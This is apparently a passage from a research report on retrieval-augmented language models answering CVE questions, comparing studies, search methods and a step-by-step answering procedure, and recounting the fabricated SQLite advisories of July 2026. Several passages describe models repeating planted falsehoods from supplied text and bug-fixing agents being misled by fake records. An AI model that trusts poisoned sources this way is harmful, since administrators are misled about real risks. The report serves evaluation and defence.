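| NVD and CWE | 476 / 5 / 1 | 262 / 58 / 162 |
| NVD, CWE and pages linked from NVD | 472 / 10 / 0 | 227 / 54 / 201 |
| The same pages, summarized first | 476 / 6 / 0 | 379 / 68 / 35 |

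NVD's page was enough for the model to answer almost every question about exploitation. Hallucinated answers to these questions fell from 400 (83%) to none with that page alone, though a few reappeared when other sources were added. Answers about remedies improved much less. Hallucinated answers fell from 335 (70%) to between 49 and 68 (10% to 14%), and the number of accurate answers varied greatly with the sources.

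The judge rated 51 exploitation answers accurate even though the model had no retrieved text, only the ID of a flaw disclosed after its training. These answers must be lucky guesses or general enough for the judge to accept. Some of the answers accepted with retrieval may be equally uninformative.

The 294 omissions with NVD alone also need careful interpretation, because they reflect what was missing from the supplied text as well as what the model overlooked. The model had only NVD's text when it answered, but the judge compared its answers with both NVD and CWE. An answer could repeat everything NVD had about a remedy and still count as an omission because it lacked CWE's advice.

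Fayyazi and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B, which refused all 482 questions when it had no retrieved text. Its responses were refusals to explain how to exploit vulnerabilities, and because the prompt asked about exploitation and remedies together, they contained no remedies either. With summaries of the retrieved pages, the model refused only 40 times. By its own grading, 331 of its answers about exploitation and 357 of its answers about remedies were accurate.

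For Llama, retrieval raised the number of hallucinated exploitation answers from 0 to 73, or 15% of all questions. As with GPT-4 and Bing, the number rose because the model answered questions it had previously refused. But these refusals were for safety reasons, not for lack of knowledge, so the test doesn't show what Llama remembered about the flaws. A fair comparison would put the questions about remedies in a separate prompt.

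### When the source contains the answer

Retrieval helps most when the supplied text states the answer explicitly. In ProveRAG, the model first classified each page by whether it was relevant to exploitation and to remedies. It marked 480 of the 482 NVD pages as relevant to exploitation and 382 as relevant to remedies. For CWE, it marked 2 entries as relevant to exploitation and 451 as relevant to remedies. It marked only 379 of the 1,130 other pages as relevant to remedies.

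These judgments match the results in the table. NVD alone was sufficient for answers about exploitation, and adding CWE raised the number of accurate remedy answers from 139 to 262. But CWE's advice applies to a whole type of weakness, so the 123 additional accurate answers don't necessarily identify which update an administrator should install.

Adding the linked pages as raw passages then lowered the number of accurate remedy answers to 227. Summarizing each page with the question in mind raised it to 379, so the amount of irrelevant text around the answer also matters. Retrieval may not help at all if the search is crude enough. Borah, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that a small Llama model was slightly less accurate with basic retrieval than with no retrieval.

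Adding the Aqua Vulnerability Database, which gives exploitation steps and remedies for each CVE, produced the largest number of accurate remedy answers. Fayyazi and colleagues compared two versions of the full system.

| Sources for both answering and grading | Exploitation: accurate / hallucinated / omission | Remedy: accurate / hallucinated / omission |
|---|---|---|
| NVD, CWE and linked pages | 460 / 22 / 0 | 384 / 66 / 32 |
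| The same, with Aqua | 479 / 3 / 0 | 469 / 0 / 13 |

The model classified Aqua's page as relevant to remedies for 479 of the 482 CVEs, so it nearly always had an explicit remedy to repeat. But the judge was now also given that page, so some of the 85 additional accurate answers may be due to the change in grading. Checking both sets of answers against the vendors' notices would separate the page's effect on the answers from its effect on the grading.

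A simple formula shows why a silent source can leave many errors. If the supplied text contains the answer to a share *c* of the questions, the overall hallucination rate is

*c* × (rate when the answer is there) + (1 − *c*) × (rate when it is not).

Suppose the retrieved record answers half the questions, and the model hallucinates on 2% of those. If the model guesses on the other half and is wrong 70% of the time, its overall hallucination rate is 36%. If it usually abstains on the other half and hallucinates on only 5%, the overall rate with the same record is 3.5%.

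When asked about remedies, Bing's chatbot behaved more like the cautious model and often replied that it had found none. ProveRAG prompted its model for detailed answers and did not mention abstaining, which may be one reason false remedies persisted until the sources covered nearly every flaw. The instruction to abstain may matter as much as the search when the question is about remedies, but it matters less for a field such as the NVD score, which most of the older entries contain.

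### How far the designs support the results

The main effects are too large to be due to chance. In ProveRAG's test, the number of accurate answers about exploitation rose from 51 when the model was given no text to 476 when it was given summarized pages. Only 6 answers were not accurate with the summaries, so retrieval could have spoiled at most 6 answers and must have improved at least 425.

Self-grading is a more serious weakness. If the judge had the same error rates with and without retrieval, it would understate the benefit of retrieval. It could exaggerate the benefit only by grading answers written with retrieved text more leniently. This is plausible, because those answers repeat wording from the pages used for grading. But leniency could explain the whole effect on exploitation only if the judge had missed nearly 400 hallucinated answers.

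Differences between retrieval methods are much less certain. The judge found 6 hallucinated exploitation answers from the summarizing method when it consulted only NVD and CWE, and 22 when it also consulted the linked pages. The increase from 5 to 10 after adding linked pages to the prompt is much smaller than that difference, so it can't show that extra pages cause hallucinations.

Using the same source for retrieval and grading is sometimes appropriate. If the question is what NVD's score is, NVD's entry is the right text to supply and the right reference. Using the same source is a problem for open questions about remedies, where each source added to the judge's evidence changes what counts as a complete or supported answer. McClanahan and colleagues avoided this in their remedy test by manually checking whether an answer named the right flaw and gave a specific, correct fix.

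Their comparison has a different weakness, because Bing's chatbot differed from GPT-4 in more than search. Microsoft wrote its own instructions for the chatbot, and the researchers could set the randomness to zero only for OpenAI's models. Bing's chatbot might therefore have done better partly because it declined to answer less often. But that alone couldn't have produced its 528 correct scores, since GPT-4 got only 7 right when a special prompt made it answer.

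The samples also favor retrieval. The 540 CVEs were several years old in 2023, so search engines had time to index pages about them. The 482 CVEs from 2024 were all critical and had CWE codes, so their records had at least some of NVD's usual detail. Neither team asked about nonexistent IDs, so their results don't show whether retrieval stops a model from inventing an entire record when the search finds nothing.

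### Comparisons on newer models

No published study appears to have tested whether the leading models of late 2026 can name the product, score and fixed version for the same CVEs with and without being given the CVE record. The closest comparisons cover links between databases, versions of software components and questions outside security.

In CTIConnect, Cheng and colleagues tested ten models. The newest were from 2025 and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered from memory, with plain embedding search, or with a search tailored to the task. The table gives average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

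| Task | From memory | Plain retrieval | Tailored retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the CWE code for a CVE description | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Find a CVE with a given weakness | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Find the CWE codes that fit a threat report | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Find the attack techniques in a threat report | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

For the first two tasks, the official databases contain the links the models had to find, and retrieval greatly improved the models' scores. GPT-5's score for naming CWE codes rose from 0.15 without retrieval to 0.75 with plain retrieval and 0.99 with tailored retrieval. The smallest model, LLaMA-3-8B, scored 0.91 with tailored retrieval, far above GPT-5's score without retrieval.

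Threat reports describe what attackers did but may not name the weakness or technique, so the model has to infer it. Retrieval helped much less here and sometimes made answers worse. GPT-5's score for attack techniques fell from 0.83 to 0.74 with plain retrieval, because the model included wrongly retrieved entries in its answers. Tailored retrieval raised the score to 0.90.

The exact gains are uncertain. The memory score for finding a CVE may be too low if the grader rejected valid examples. An appendix that splits the results by date gives plain retrieval scores of 0.97 to 1.00 on the first two tasks, higher than any of the ten models achieved in the main results. This discrepancy casts doubt on the advantage of tailored over plain retrieval. Retrieval still has a large advantage over memory on these tasks in both sets of results.

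*CortexCTI* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), from a related group, tested newer models as agents, which choose their own searches. Each agent had the same database records. It either searched them as raw files with ordinary commands, or used written task instructions and tools made for looking up entries and following official links. The scores below are for finding a CVE's CWE code.

| Model, tested in 2026 | Raw files | Lookup tools and instructions |
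|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

No test had the models answer from memory, so these figures measure the value of better access rather than of retrieval itself. They do show that finding the right record isn't always enough for recent models. In 47% of GPT-5.4's failures with raw files on the tasks that link databases, the agent had found the record but had not extracted the answer. An investigation with GPT-5.4 and the lookup tools took about 7 seconds and cost 2.6 cents on average, whereas in 2023 ChatGPT needed 20 seconds to 5 minutes to summarize one CVE's documents.

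Error rates with search were higher on a test of harder, more general questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, which has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, and GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38% with search. Many of these questions have no single official record, so error rates for advisory fields should be lower, but no one seems to have measured them for these models.

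The benefit of retrieval also depends on a model's error rate without it, which may be falling. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe* examined recommendations of software versions, which resemble answers about which version fixes a vulnerability. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented about one version in four. The best newer model without access to outside data invented about one in 16. Sonatype sells tools for managing software components, so it has an interest in showing that models need outside data. If its figures are right, retrieval could have reduced this error rate by up to 25 percentage points for the older models but only about 6 for the best newer one. Popular components may account for much of the improvement, so retrieval could still help a lot with an obscure CVE.

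## Making sure the right record is retrieved and used

Retrieval can make answers worse if the search returns the wrong record. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.32 for correctness without retrieval and 0.28 with a basic retrieval system. Better retrieval raised the same model's score to 0.83. The difficulty comes mostly from searching for similar text when the question already contains an exact identifier.

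### Why searches confuse neighboring IDs

An embedding represents the meaning of text, but the string CVE-2016-3722 has almost no meaning. Changing its last digit from 2 to 6 barely alters the text, so it may barely alter the embedding. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), which analyzes the use of language models to test systems by attacking them, describes the same problem with version numbers.

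The rest of the record may not help, because neighboring records are often similar too. A question that contains only "Jenkins" and an ID matches all seven flaws in the May 2016 notice about equally well.

Keyword search handles rare strings better. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives a word more weight if it appears often in one record and in few others. BM25 is a refinement in which repeating a word adds less each time and long records get no unfair advantage. In one common version, a word that appears in *n* of *N* records has a rarity weight of

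ln((*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5) + 1).

With 300,000 records, a word found in 100,000 of them has a weight of 1.1, a product name found in 1,500 has a weight of 5.3, and an ID found in just one has a weight of 12.2. A match on the ID therefore counts for more than twice as much as a match on the product.

Searching for a CVE ID works only if the ID is in the text that the program searches, and databases often keep it in a separate field. Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, collected 159 GHSA advisories and found a CVE ID in the text of only 6. Punctuation can also cause a miss, because a program that splits text only at spaces will treat "CVE-2016-3722?" and "CVE-2016-3722" as different words.

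Direct lookup avoids these problems. A program extracts the ID from the question and requests the record filed under exactly that ID. If the ID is fake, the lookup returns nothing, whereas an embedding search normally returns the nearest records, even if they are irrelevant.

### Comparing the search methods

Bacellar tested these methods on the harder task of finding the release note that announces a fix. None of the 159 release notes contained the CVE ID. The collection also held the 159 original disclosures and 2,000 synthetic ones. The table shows how often the right release note was among the first five results.

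| Search method | Question names the product and CVE ID | Question only describes the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 64% | 14% |
| Embeddings, small model (MiniLM) | 13% | 27% |
| Embeddings, larger model (E5-large) | 7% | 25% |
| Lookup, after a BM25 search if there is no ID | 100% | 97.5% |

In the last row, when the question had no ID, BM25 first found the disclosure, and the program then took the CVE ID from the disclosure's data and looked up the matching release note. The larger embedding model was no better than the small one, because a question about a vulnerability resembles the disclosure more than it resembles a release note.

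The 100% is partly a result of the design, since every question followed one template and the index already linked each release note to its ID. Real indexes have gaps. When Bacellar queried OSV.dev, a public vulnerability database, with the correct IDs, it had entries for only 23 of the 159.

Better search also improved the answers. GPT-4o-mini wrongly stated that a flaw was unpatched for 39% of questions after an embedding search, and for 16% after the two-step search. Since the two-step search nearly always found the release note, most of the remaining errors probably came from the model misreading it.

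Embeddings are still useful for questions without an ID. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a study of program code search, found that embeddings beat keyword search only when the query named no rare identifier, and that combining the two methods worked better than either alone. In Bacellar's test, BM25 was slightly better than embeddings at finding a disclosure from its description. But a language model had written the descriptions from the disclosures, so they probably shared more words with the disclosures than a real user's question would.

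### CRVA-TGRAG

Zhou and colleagues built a system called CRVA-TGRAG to answer questions about CVE records that had changed. They used high-severity records from before 2024 that had been modified by the end of that year. They report 1,260 records in their introduction but 1,060 in their description of the dataset.

They improved basic retrieval in two ways. First, the program split the text only where its meaning changed sharply, to keep each CVE's details together, and attached the CVE ID to the longer document each passage came from. Second, the search weighted BM25 at 75% and embeddings at 25% because the questions contained IDs.

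They also trained two smaller models by direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to prefer one kind over another. Here the preferred answers contained the updated record.

| Model and method | Context recall | Faithfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, from memory | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini, basic retrieval | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
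| GPT-4o-mini, improved retrieval | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, preference-tuned, improved retrieval | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 8B, preference-tuned, improved retrieval | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

Basic retrieval found almost none of the needed information but still scored 0.70 for faithfulness, which measures only whether the retrieved text supports the answer. When retrieval improved, correctness nearly tripled but faithfulness fell, so an evaluator who looked only at faithfulness would have kept basic retrieval.

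The correctness scores come from RAGAS, an open-source evaluation toolkit, and are not percentages of right answers. By default, RAGAS bases a quarter of the score on similarity of meaning. Similarity was about 0.8 even for the worst methods, so under that default an answer with no correct facts could still score about 0.2. The scores of 0.28 and 0.32 may therefore both mean the model got very little right.

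The improved system's scores are also hard to reconcile. Its retrieved text contained only 46% of the claims in the reference answers. If GPT-4o-mini had used all of those claims and done as well on the rest as it did from memory, it would have scored about 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.32 = 0.63, but it scored 0.83. At least one of the automatic measures may be unreliable, so although the improvement is probably real, its size is uncertain.

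The benefit of preference tuning is less clear, because the same small models were not tested with improved retrieval but without tuning. The difference between 0.83 and 0.88 could come from the choice of model. Without retrieval, the tuned models scored only 0.26 and 0.24, so tuning did not make up for the missing record.

The labels on the paper's headline figures also appear to be swapped. The introduction reports that correctness rose from 0.49 to 0.76 and faithfulness from 0.36 to 0.88, but the results table lists the first pair as faithfulness scores and the second as correctness scores. The larger gain also compares two different models, since the 0.36 is Claude 3.5 Haiku's score when answering from memory.

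### Separating search errors from reading errors

A wrong answer can come from a failed search or from misreading the right record. Suppose a search finds the right record for 90% of questions. The model answers 97% of those correctly, and 5% of the rest. Overall accuracy is

0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.878, or 87.8%.

In 1,000 questions, that leaves 122 without a correct answer, 95 because of search errors and 27 because of reading errors. The search is the better place to start, because perfect search would raise accuracy to 97%, while perfect reading would raise it only to 90.5%.

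To measure retrieval and use separately, an evaluator can log the ID of every retrieved record and test the model under three conditions, in which it answers from memory, with the search, and with the right record supplied by hand. Any errors in the third condition are reading errors or faults in the answer key.

Borah and colleagues ran something close to this in 2025, using Llama 3 8B and the 466 true-or-false statements about CVEs from SECURE.

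| Text supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| Embedding search | 57.6% |
| Embeddings and BM25 | 62.5% |
| The same, with a bonus for passages containing the CVE ID | 72.7% |
| Text prepared by hand | 82.8% |

With no text, the model answered "false" every time, so its 59.2% score is the share of statements that were false. Embedding search scored lower. Matching the ID produced the largest gain of any automatic step, about 10 points. The best search scored 72.7%. If the model scored 82.8% whenever it got usable text and 59.2% otherwise, that search supplied usable text for about 57% of the questions: (72.7 − 59.2)/(82.8 − 59.2).

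Search did not cause the remaining 17% of errors, which the model made with hand-prepared text. Some may not be the model's fault either. In an example from Borah and colleagues, the model was given the statement that CVE-2024-5022 affects Firefox for iOS before version 126. The search found text naming "Focus for iOS", the model answered "false", and the researchers counted this as a misreading. Focus is a separate Mozilla browser, so the model was arguably right.

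Randomness in the model's output also caused some errors. When Borah and colleagues lowered the temperature setting, which controls that randomness, from 0.7 to 0.01, accuracy with the best search rose from 72.7% to 76.3%.

### Reading errors in ChatNVD

*ChatNVD* (Chopra, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that searches NVD with TF-IDF. They chose TF-IDF because computing embeddings for the whole database would have been too slow and expensive. However, their test skipped the search and used a script to put the full NVD record into each prompt, so the results measure only how well the models read a record they were given. They also didn't test the models without the record, so the results can't show how much supplying it helped.

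The test had 125 questions, five about each of 25 CVEs. The questions covered the publication date, the description, the overall CVSS score, and the exploitability and impact scores used to compute it.

| Result | GPT-4o Mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | LLaMA 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Omissions | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| Processing failures | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| Accuracy implied by these counts | 90% | 68% | 78% |
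| Average accuracy reported for the five batches | 95% | 82% | 75% |
| Descriptions | All 25 complete | 18 of 25 blank | Partial or incomplete |
| Impact scores | At least 93% | 64% | 84% |

GPT-4o Mini also got 98% of the overall scores and 97% of the dates right. Its reported accuracy was at least 92% in every batch, but 12 failures in 125 questions would mean 90.4%. Both accuracy rows rank GPT-4o Mini first, but they rank Gemini and LLaMA differently. Partial credit might explain some of these discrepancies, since one batch of 25 questions has a reported accuracy of 97%, which is impossible if answers are marked only right or wrong.

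Record length explains some of the failures. The record for CVE-2022-33248 had about 31,415 tokens, far more than LLaMA 3's limit of about 8,000. It fit within Gemini's limit, but Gemini still failed all five questions about it. Both models also struggled with CVE-2016-9733, whose record had only 3,235 tokens. LLaMA replied that it had no information about that ID, only about some IBM products, probably those in the record it had been given.

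In long records, accuracy was about 70% to 80% for details near the beginning or end but 0% to 50% for details in the middle.

None of these 125 questions needed a language model. Chopra and colleagues used a program to extract the reference answers from the same records they gave the models, so that program could have answered every question without error.

### When more text makes answers worse

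Answering some questions, especially about remedies, requires more than the NVD record. Fayyazi and colleagues compared two ways of supplying additional pages to GPT-4o-mini. With chunking, the program cut all the pages into 15,000-character passages and supplied the ten most similar to the question. With summarizing, the model read the NVD entry, the CWE entry and each linked page in turn, and summarized what was relevant to exploiting or fixing the flaw.

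Summarizing raised the share of accurate remedy answers from 47% to 79%, entirely by reducing omissions. Among the answers that weren't omissions, the hallucinated share fell only from 19% to 15%, so summarizing did more to help the model find the remedy than to prevent hallucination. Summarizing also adds a step where the model can drop a detail such as the LTS version.

Extra text can also supply false details. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 27 openly available models write rules for Snort, a program that detects suspicious network traffic. The models received a description of a network and its CVEs, and in some tests they also received proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw.

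Adding the code increased the average input from about 7,500 tokens to more than 58,000. The share of rules with valid syntax rose from 67% to 75%, but the share with hallucinations rose from 2.81% to 12.91%. Di Filippo and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- The models had more material to confuse.
- The code contained example network addresses that the models could copy.
- The code encouraged the models to write more specific rules, which they often couldn't do correctly.

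The percentages don't apply to questions about advisories, and they cover only network addresses and vulnerabilities that didn't belong to the supplied network, both of which are easy to detect. But copying from examples is a risk with advisories too. An exploit write-up may mention the version its author tested, and a model could report that version as the fixed one.

### An answering procedure that can be checked

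Telling the model to abstain is not enough protection against a bad search. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with passages containing a planted falsehood. Of the answers the models gave, 59.6% repeated the falsehood, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that larger models also often hallucinated instead of abstaining when the supplied text lacked the answer.

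Ordinary code can make many of these decisions instead. *Hallucinations at the Firewall* (Woo, 2026) proposes testing rule-based checks of CVE IDs along with abstention, but has no results yet. The following procedure combines such checks with the methods that worked best in the studies above.

1. Validate the ID. Accept "CVE", a year from 1999 onward and a number of at least four digits, with no upper limit on its length. Then check the CVE Program's list. If the ID is reserved, rejected or missing, report that and stop.
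2. Look up the record by its exact ID, and confirm that the record returned has the same ID. If the user gave no ID, search by keywords and embeddings, then ask the user to confirm the match.
3. Copy structured fields by code. Scores, vectors, weakness codes and dates should go directly from the record into the answer. This would have prevented most of the wrong vectors from Bing's chatbot in 2023, provided that it had found the NVD entry.
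4. Give the model only the text it needs for the rest. For a description, that is the record's own description. For a remedy, it is usually the vendor's notice linked from the record.
5. Cite the source and field for each statement, such as "4.3 (NVD, CVSS version 3 score)". A program can then check that every number and version in the answer appears in the cited field.
6. Abstain when a field is empty. The code should write "NVD has no CVSS version 3 score for this CVE" itself, so that the model has no chance to fill the gap.

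In the earlier example, the second step would catch the 10% of questions for which the search found the wrong record. If the program abstained on them, false answers would fall from as much as 12.2% to at most 2.7%, though it would also lose a few answers that were correct by luck. Exact lookup would instead retrieve the right record for most of those questions.

Code that copies from a record also copies any errors in it. For example, GHSA's structured field for CVE-2016-3722 omits the LTS fix. An answer about versions should therefore include the description too.

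To find out which steps are worth keeping, an evaluator can remove them one at a time and ask the same questions again.

| Step removed | Questions that test it | Fault to look for |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation | Fake, reserved and rejected IDs | Invented records |
| Exact lookup, replaced by embedding search | Neighboring IDs, such as CVE-2016-3721 to CVE-2016-3727 | Misattribution |
| Copying by code | Scores and vectors | Contradicted or malformed values |
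| Limiting the text | Remedies | Omissions, and versions taken from the wrong page |
| Citation check | Free descriptions | Unsupported statements |
| Abstention on empty fields | Records without a score or fixed version | Invented values |

If removing a step doesn't change the results, another step may be doing the same job. For example, without ID validation, exact lookup will still return nothing for a fake ID, and the program can still abstain. The evaluator should therefore also remove overlapping steps together before deciding that any of them is unnecessary.

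## When the source entry is false, outdated or incomplete

Exact lookup, copying by code and citation checks keep an answer close to the record, but they don't protect against errors in the record itself. On 30 July 2026, for example, NVD had an entry for CVE-2026-51302 that described a critical flaw in SQLite, a small database engine inside many other programs. The flaw did not exist, so a chatbot that quoted the entry perfectly would have misled its user.

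### Agreement with the record and truth

That answer contains no hallucination by the definition used so far, since the source entry supports every statement in it. Calling it a hallucination would confuse repeating a false record, which is fixed by correcting the data, with misstating a record, which is fixed by changing the prompt or the code around the model.

It is cleaner to keep the nine labels for agreement with the saved entry and add a second column for truth, with the values "true", "false" and "unknown". A statement that agrees with the entry but is false is then a source error. Suppose a grader has managed to settle the truth of 200 answers:

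| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the entry | 184 | 6 |
| Does not agree | 2 | 8 |

Of the model's answers, 95% agree with the source entry and 93% are true. A model that copied every entry perfectly would still give at least 8 false answers. Six of these come from the source errors in the table. The other two are on questions that the tested model answered correctly even though the entry was wrong. A grader who checked only agreement would have marked those two correct answers as mistakes.

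Whether an answer is correct also depends on the wording of the question. On 30 July, 9.8 was the right answer to "What is NVD's score for CVE-2026-51302?" but not to "How severe is CVE-2026-51302?" An answer that attributes the 9.8 to NVD is true, but an administrator who reads it will probably still look for a patch. For questions about severity, products and remedies, the truth column should therefore judge answers against the flaw itself rather than NVD's page.

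### The SQLite advisories of July 2026

The false entries came from a GitHub account called programmervuln, which published 55 advisories. Many concerned SQLite, and *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists two other targets, an image library and an audio library. MITRE issued the IDs and published the record for CVE-2026-51302 on 27 July. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) preserves the first version of that record. It states without qualification that there is a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, but it lists the vendor, product and version as "n/a".

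Other organizations then added details that made the record look more credible. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), an analysis for the security company JFrog, reports that NVD soon listed several of the flaws as critical and that CISA's program for enriching CVE records also rated them critical. These ratings may not have been independent. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows that the 9.8 score was added in the same edit as ratings under CISA's SSVC scheme. Red Hat at first scored the flaw 10.0, because it assumed that the damage would spread beyond the vulnerable component, but its vector was otherwise identical to the 9.8 vector.

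On 29 July the Dutch national cybersecurity center repeated the false description in a warning, NCSC-NL's *Security Advisory NCSC-2026-0268 [1.0.0]* (2026), and added that SQLite's developers had released updates to fix the problem.

By then at least one person had looked at the code. Nair (2026) had opened a bug report, *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*, on 28 July about one of the other IDs, for the Linux distribution Fedora. Petr Khartskhaev, who was assigned the bug, closed it less than five hours later, calling that report and a related one "completely bogus". Version 3.41, which both reports named, didn't contain the code in question. The line numbers matched a much newer version, 3.53.4, but that version didn't have the error either, and the supplied demonstration didn't work.

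Berger's analysis, dated 30 July, covers six of the SQLite entries in detail.

| Entry and score | Claim in the advisory | What Berger found |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302, 9.8 | A function in version 3.41 uses released memory | SQLite gained that function in 2025 |
| CVE-2026-51303, 9.8 | Version 3.51.3 fixed the flaw in one file | The file is the same in 3.51.2 and 3.51.3 |
| CVE-2026-51300, 9.1 | Two numbered lines mishandle a pointer | One line is a comment and the other allocates memory |
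| CVE-2026-51297, 8.8 | A JSON function reads released memory | Version 3.41.0 has no such function |
| CVE-2026-51296, 7.5 | The flaw is on lines 3555 and 3575 | The file has 2,706 lines in 3.41.0 |
| CVE-2026-51304, 7.5 | Code reads a list after deleting it | SQLite clears the pointer to the list immediately |

JFrog's researchers also compiled the official SQLite releases and ran each advisory's demonstration under a tool that detects memory errors. Three of the six demonstrations ran as ordinary queries, three failed as invalid SQL or JSON, and none caused a crash. SQLite's vulnerability page listed none of the six advisories.

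No single check proves that an advisory is false. A missing function might only mean that the reporter gave the wrong version number, so Khartskhaev's look at the newer code was useful. An AI-text detector also flagged the advisories, but this is weak evidence because people now use language models to write up real flaws. Taken together, though, the failed demonstrations and impossible code references show that the six advisories are almost certainly false. Berger reaches the same conclusion about 54 of the 55 advisories, though less detail has been published about the others. The remaining advisory described a real bug, but its CVE data was unverified.

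SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, had already warned users in a forum post of 29 July, *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026), that they could probably assume any new SQLite CVE was fake. He reported that the Linux company SUSE had checked many of the entries with Claude, which labelled them as fabricated. MITRE withdrew the records on 31 July. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026) has the replacement text, which begins "DO NOT USE THIS CVE RECORD" and explains that the report was not a security issue. NVD marked its entry as rejected within the hour and removed the score.

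In the French news report *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »*, Baba Aissa (2026) credits Hipp's persistence for the withdrawal. Hipp credits pressure from other people, writing that MITRE ignores SQLite's developers and did not try to contact them about the reports. When a forum member suggested that SQLite become a CVE Numbering Authority and control its own IDs, Hipp declined because of the amount of process involved.

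Coopersmith says the reports got through because MITRE and most other authorities that assign IDs for other people's code work on an honor system. They often lack the money, software or information to reproduce a report. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, says AI agents that fix bugs are the systems most likely to be fooled. Such an agent might search for the nonexistent function, fail to find it, and change other code instead.

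NVD's entry for CVE-2026-51297 stayed up for just under four days. A system that retrieved from NVD in that period would very probably have repeated the false claims. This is an inference, because no published test appears to have tried the SQLite entries on such a system. The closest evidence comes from two experiments described earlier, the one with wrong records in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* and the test of planted falsehoods, in which models often relied on the text they were given. SUSE's experience suggests otherwise, but SUSE had asked for an assessment of the entries, and a chatbot instructed to answer only from NVD isn't asked to assess them.

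### Old copies and changed records

MITRE withdrew CVE-2026-51302, but not every copy of the entry showed the withdrawal. In early August, the severity a program found still depended on which copy it checked and when that copy was last updated.

| Source | Date | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat, first score | 29 July | 10.0 |
| NVD, before the withdrawal | 30 July | 9.8 |
| Red Hat, revised score | 30 July | 7.6 |
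| NVD, after the withdrawal | 31 July | None (rejected) |
| OSV | 1 August | 7.5 |
| Dutch advisory, structured data | 3 August | 10.0 |

A program copied OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) from the official CVE list. The entry last changed about 13 hours after the withdrawal, yet it still describes the flaw as real. The Dutch center, NCSC-NL (2026), corrected its advisory by striking out the text and adding that a language model had very probably hallucinated the vulnerability. But the structured part of the same file still lists SQLite as "known_affected" with a score of 10.0, so a program that reads only those fields will miss the correction.

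Genuine records also change. Zhou and colleagues, who built a retrieval system for this problem, count more than 30,000 changed records among over 200,000 vulnerabilities from the past decade, or about 15%. In 2024 alone, they found 3,332 modified records with IDs from earlier years. Many edits only add a reference or reword a sentence, so probably fewer than 15% of old copies would produce a wrong answer.

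A model can therefore answer differently from memory, from an old index and from the live record. Suppose someone asks about CVE-2026-51302 in August. If the model's training data ended in December 2025, it doesn't include the ID, so the model will abstain or invent an answer. With an index from 30 July, the same model will answer 9.8. With the live record, it should answer that MITRE has withdrawn the ID. A later model might even repeat the 9.8 from memory if its training data includes more copies of the false description than of the short rejection notice.

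To tell these cases apart, a grader needs the indexed copy of the entry and a copy fetched on the day of the test. An answer that matches only the indexed copy is outdated because the index is, so changing the model won't fix it.

A slow index doesn't filter out short-lived errors either. An index refreshed once a week has a 4/7 chance of picking up an error that lasts four days, and then keeps it for seven. The average exposure is 4/7 × 7 = 4 days, the same as with live lookup, but part of it comes after the official correction.

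### Errors and blank fields in NVD

Ordinary mistakes in real records are less extreme than fabricated records but harder to notice, and researchers have been finding them in NVD for more than a decade. In *The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data*, Nguyen and Massacci (2013) checked whether the Chrome versions that NVD listed as vulnerable really were, because almost all of the browser's flaws seemed to date from its first versions. According to *On NVD Users' Attitudes, Experiences, Hopes and Hurdles* (2024), the experiment covered 539 vulnerabilities and 12 versions and found 25% of the versions wrongly specified.

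Later studies found problems in other fields and products. Anwar, Abusnaina and colleagues (2020), in *Cleaning the NVD*, report inconsistent or incomplete publication dates, vendor and product names, severity scores and weakness types. They also corrected the database and showed that the corrections affect the results of analyses based on it. *VulCPE* (2025) cites Dong and colleagues, described earlier, as evidence that only a fraction of CVE summaries accurately match the software versions in NVD's entries. That comparison shows that the two sources disagree, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

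These figures can't be used as NVD's error rate in 2026, because they are old and the best-measured one covers a single browser. But they show how much a faulty reference could distort a test. If a quarter of the reference versions were wrong, a model that copied them exactly would score 100% for agreement with the reference, though only 75% of its answers would be true. A model that always gave the true versions would score 75% for agreement.

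Source entries can also have blank fields. In *Evaluating Zero-Shot Chatgpt Performance on Predicting CVE Data From Vulnerability Descriptions*, Turtiainen, Yousefnezhad and colleagues drew up to 7,000 NVD entries for each year from 2002 to 2023, 113,228 in all. Of these, 32,616 (29%) had no usable weakness code, and only 47,200 (42%) had a CVSS version 3 score. Most of the entries without a version 3 score predate version 3.

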